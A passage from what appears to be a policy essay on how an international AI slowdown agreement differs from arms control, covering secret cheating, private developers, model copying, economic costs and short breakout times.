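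American developers keep secrets too. METR could not fully publish its evidence even after Anthropic had invited it in, so Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that they could see what American companies were doing. The United States still seems more likely to leave openly than to cheat in secret, while the reverse seems true of China.

### Where the comparison with arms control may mislead

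Private companies build frontier AI, mostly for private customers, so a company could break the limits without its government's knowledge. South Korea says its scientists ran their uranium experiment without the government's knowledge. Governments may also depend on companies to report how close their systems are to a limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Private development makes breaches more likely than the historical record suggests, but it also means that employees and competitors might report them.

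A state that cheats on an AI slowdown and then returns to compliance may keep what it gained, because nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could destroy its banned missiles while Americans watched. The ease of copying models therefore makes cheating more attractive, but it also makes a lead harder to keep, because a rival can steal a model or learn from it. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. The added incentive to cheat probably matters more for an agreement, since inspectors could never confirm that a violation had been undone.

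Limits on warships and missiles saved governments money, while a limit on AI could cost them a great deal. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If a slowdown reduced growth by one percentage point a year for five years, the country would lose about $4.5 trillion in total. The loss would be smaller if existing models remained in use and kept improving. Most of the civilian benefits require selling AI openly to millions of customers, so they give governments more reason to withdraw than to cheat.

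Finally, governments would have much less time to respond than they had with battleships. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a pause would overtake the leader in 12 months. If its research and its copying both went twice as fast and the capability gap stayed the same, it would take six months. Less time to respond makes cheating more likely to succeed and gives a nervous government more reason to leave on weak evidence of cheating. A government could prepare by keeping data centres and research teams ready to restart, but that would shorten its breakout time and give its rival more to fear.
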